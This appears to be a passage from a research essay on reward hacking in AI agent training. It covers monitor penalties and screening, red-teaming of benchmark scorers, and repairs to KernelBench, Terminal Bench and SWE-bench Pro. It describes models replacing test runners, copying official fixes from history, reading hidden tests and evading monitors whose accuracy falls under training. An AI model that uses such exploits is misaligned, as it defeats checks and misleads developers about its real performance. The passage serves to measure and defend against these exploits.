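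A simple calculation shows when a penalty is enough. Suppose a pass earns 1, the monitor catches a share $s$ of exploits, and a caught exploit earns $-\lambda$. If honest attempts pass with probability $p$, and the exploit otherwise always works, cheating still pays on average whenever

$$(1-s) - \lambda s > p.$$

If a monitor catches 60% of exploits, about as many as the one in CUDA-L1, and only cancels their reward ($\lambda = 0$), cheating has an expected reward of 0.4. That is less than the expected reward for honest work on a task that honest attempts pass half the time. On a task that they pass 1% of the time, it is 40 times as much, and the penalty $\lambda$ would have to be at least 0.65 to remove the incentive to cheat. A given penalty therefore deters cheating least on hard tasks, where surprising passes are most likely to be exploits.

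In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B can replace the function that runs its tests. Experiments there compared two ways of handling episodes flagged by a monitor. A penalty lowered their reward, while screening left them out of the training update. Without either, the trained model hacked about 79% of the test problems. With a monitor that was always right, the rate was close to zero under the penalty and 0.9% under screening, and both resulting models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

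Imperfect monitors gave mixed results. A language model judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. Penalties based on it gave some protection, while two of the three screening runs ended in widespread hacking, and the model learned less with both methods. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy failed to prevent hacking in one penalty run, but a probe on the model's activations, with 80% accuracy, prevented it in every penalty run. A monitor's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether a penalty will work, and about three runs per method are too few to settle the question.

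False alarms are a bigger danger if the flag comes from the score alone. In the earlier example with normal residuals, 62% of the flagged episodes were honest, so penalising every flagged episode would punish the agent for some of its best work. Developers should therefore inspect episodes with surprising gains and penalise only those they confirm as exploits.

Once the monitor's verdict affects the reward, training changes the agent partly in response to that verdict, so a fall in the number of flags no longer shows that exploits have become rarer. In the runs that ended in hacking, the monitor's accuracy dropped by about 16 percentage points between the start and the end, although there were too few such runs to establish why. Deng and colleagues give this problem with monitors as one reason for predicting hacking before training. A lab that uses penalties should keep at least one detector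 out of the reward, and the score residual is an easy one to reserve.

Repairs written by language models can fail, so they are useful only if someone runs them. Rajan had a language model write tests to block exploits, then ran each test against the official solution, and 61.9% of the tests rejected it. A language model judge reported that seven tasks had been repaired, but running the tests showed that only one had. When Rajan kept only tests that accepted the official solution and rejected the wrong fix, the process produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one set of training data.

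Some faults can't be fixed by improving the scorer. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover it. Zhong and colleagues explain that the result looks identical to an ordinary deletion inside the test container. The designers would have to change the environment or drop the task.

### Attacking the scorer before training

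A serious objection to this approach is that by the time a surprisingly high score appears, the agent has already found the exploit and may have learned from it. Wang and colleagues argue that monitoring after the fact is costly and unreliable, and that designers should attack their own benchmarks before anyone uses them. Their tool, BenchJack, maps how a benchmark computes its scores, looks for eight kinds of flaw and writes a working exploit. On nine of the ten benchmarks, its exploits achieved nearly perfect scores without solving a single task.

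Zhong and colleagues told three leading models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the scorer's code, and the models succeeded on 323 (16%). To repair such tasks, the researchers set up a loop of three agents. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the scorer to block it, and a solver checks that honest work still passes. The hacker then attacks the new version. The hacker in this loop may read the scorer's code, which lets a weaker model find faults that a stronger one might later find without seeing the code. Fixes to shared code also spread between tasks. The final scorer for the first KernelBench problem contained fixes from 13 other problems and none from its own.

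*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) improved the method by first moving the scorer to a separate environment that receives only the files it needs. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after each version of the loop.

| Test | Attacker | Before | After | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, published exploits (Zhong and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% | 98%, then 98% |
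| Terminal Bench, published exploits (Zhong and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% | 76%, then 65% |
| Terminal Bench, no hints (Zhong and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% | 76%, then 65% |
| Terminal Bench, no hints (Zeng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 12% | 93%, then 91% |
| Terminal Bench, attacker reads the scorer (Zeng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 99% | 63% | 93%, then 91% |

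The KernelBench result is impressive, but it needs two qualifications. The loop's final scorer rejected every honest attempt, because the loop's solver was a fixed reference program that never used the standard way of submitting GPU code. The researchers then had a model relax the scorer, and the 98% comes from that relaxed version. They also counted an attack as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12×. An exploit that reported a 2× speedup would have counted as a failure, so the 0% covers only exploits with large reported speedups.

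Unlike searching by score, auditing can find exploits whose scores look ordinary. Rajan took 873 runs that had passed their tests and been used as training data for a coding model, and compared each patch with the official fix. On inputs that the task described, 169 patches (19.4%) gave different results from the official fix, and a language model judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. Very few of these passes would have looked unusual.

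Rajan also tested something close to a residual for whole tasks. Across 134 published entries on a set of software repair tasks, agents passed the exploitable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. Most of that gap disappeared when Rajan compared the exploitable tasks with tasks that the attacker could pass, honestly or not. A pass rate above the forecast was therefore mainly a sign that the task was passable, and only weak evidence of a fault.

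### Exploits that survive an audit or a repair

An audit can only find exploits that its attacker is able to find. On Rajan's 49 software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22.4%, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 57.8%. Counts also differ between papers. Zeng and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both report 3,632 exploit episodes, but the former report them across 409 of 1,860 tasks and the latter across 323 of 1,968.

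Training also involves far more attempts than any audit. The hacker in the loop of Zhong and colleagues had at most 30 tries per task. If an exploit turns up in one try in a thousand, 30 tries have a 3% chance of finding it, while 100,000 training episodes would contain about 100 examples. This comparison somewhat overstates training's advantage, because a model told to cheat will find most exploits more readily than one trying to do well. Having few tries also limits the tests that follow a repair. After hardening, Claude Opus 5 failed in all three tries to exploit 201 of the 295 tasks it had previously exploited, but three failures on a single task are consistent with a success rate of up to 63%.

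Repairing a benchmark can still leave it open to other exploits. After one round of patches, the original exploits BenchJack had found almost never worked. But when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks from scratch, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, three rounds of patches brought that share below 10%, and on two of them to zero. Human repairs also leave gaps. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version and found exploits in 23.

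Luo and colleagues followed three repairs closely. In the first task, the agent had copied the official fix from the project's version history. The task's settings also mentioned that fix in a field that the software running the test never used, so editing the field would have changed nothing. The repair had to remove the history from the environment where the agent worked.

In the second, three models had downloaded a description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. Because they had found it in different places, the researchers cut off network access instead of blocking a single address. Each model then tried three times. Only Claude Fable 5 passed, on one of its attempts, and two judges confirmed that it had done the geometry itself.

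After the third repair, the researchers replayed the saved command that had retrieved protected material, and it failed. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. The researchers deleted the copy, and no later attempt reached the material. This is limited evidence that the repair was complete, because if one attempt in seven could still find another copy, eight attempts in a row would all miss it 29% of the time.

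Rescoring and replaying saved episodes can confirm that a repair blocks the known exploit, but only fresh attempts can reveal another one. Searching for surprising gains takes little effort and can continue after testing of the repair has finished. The repair removes the easy passes, so the forecast for the task should fall to the rate of passes without exploits, which may be very low. If it is, each new pass will be surprising again, and there will be few enough for someone to read them all.
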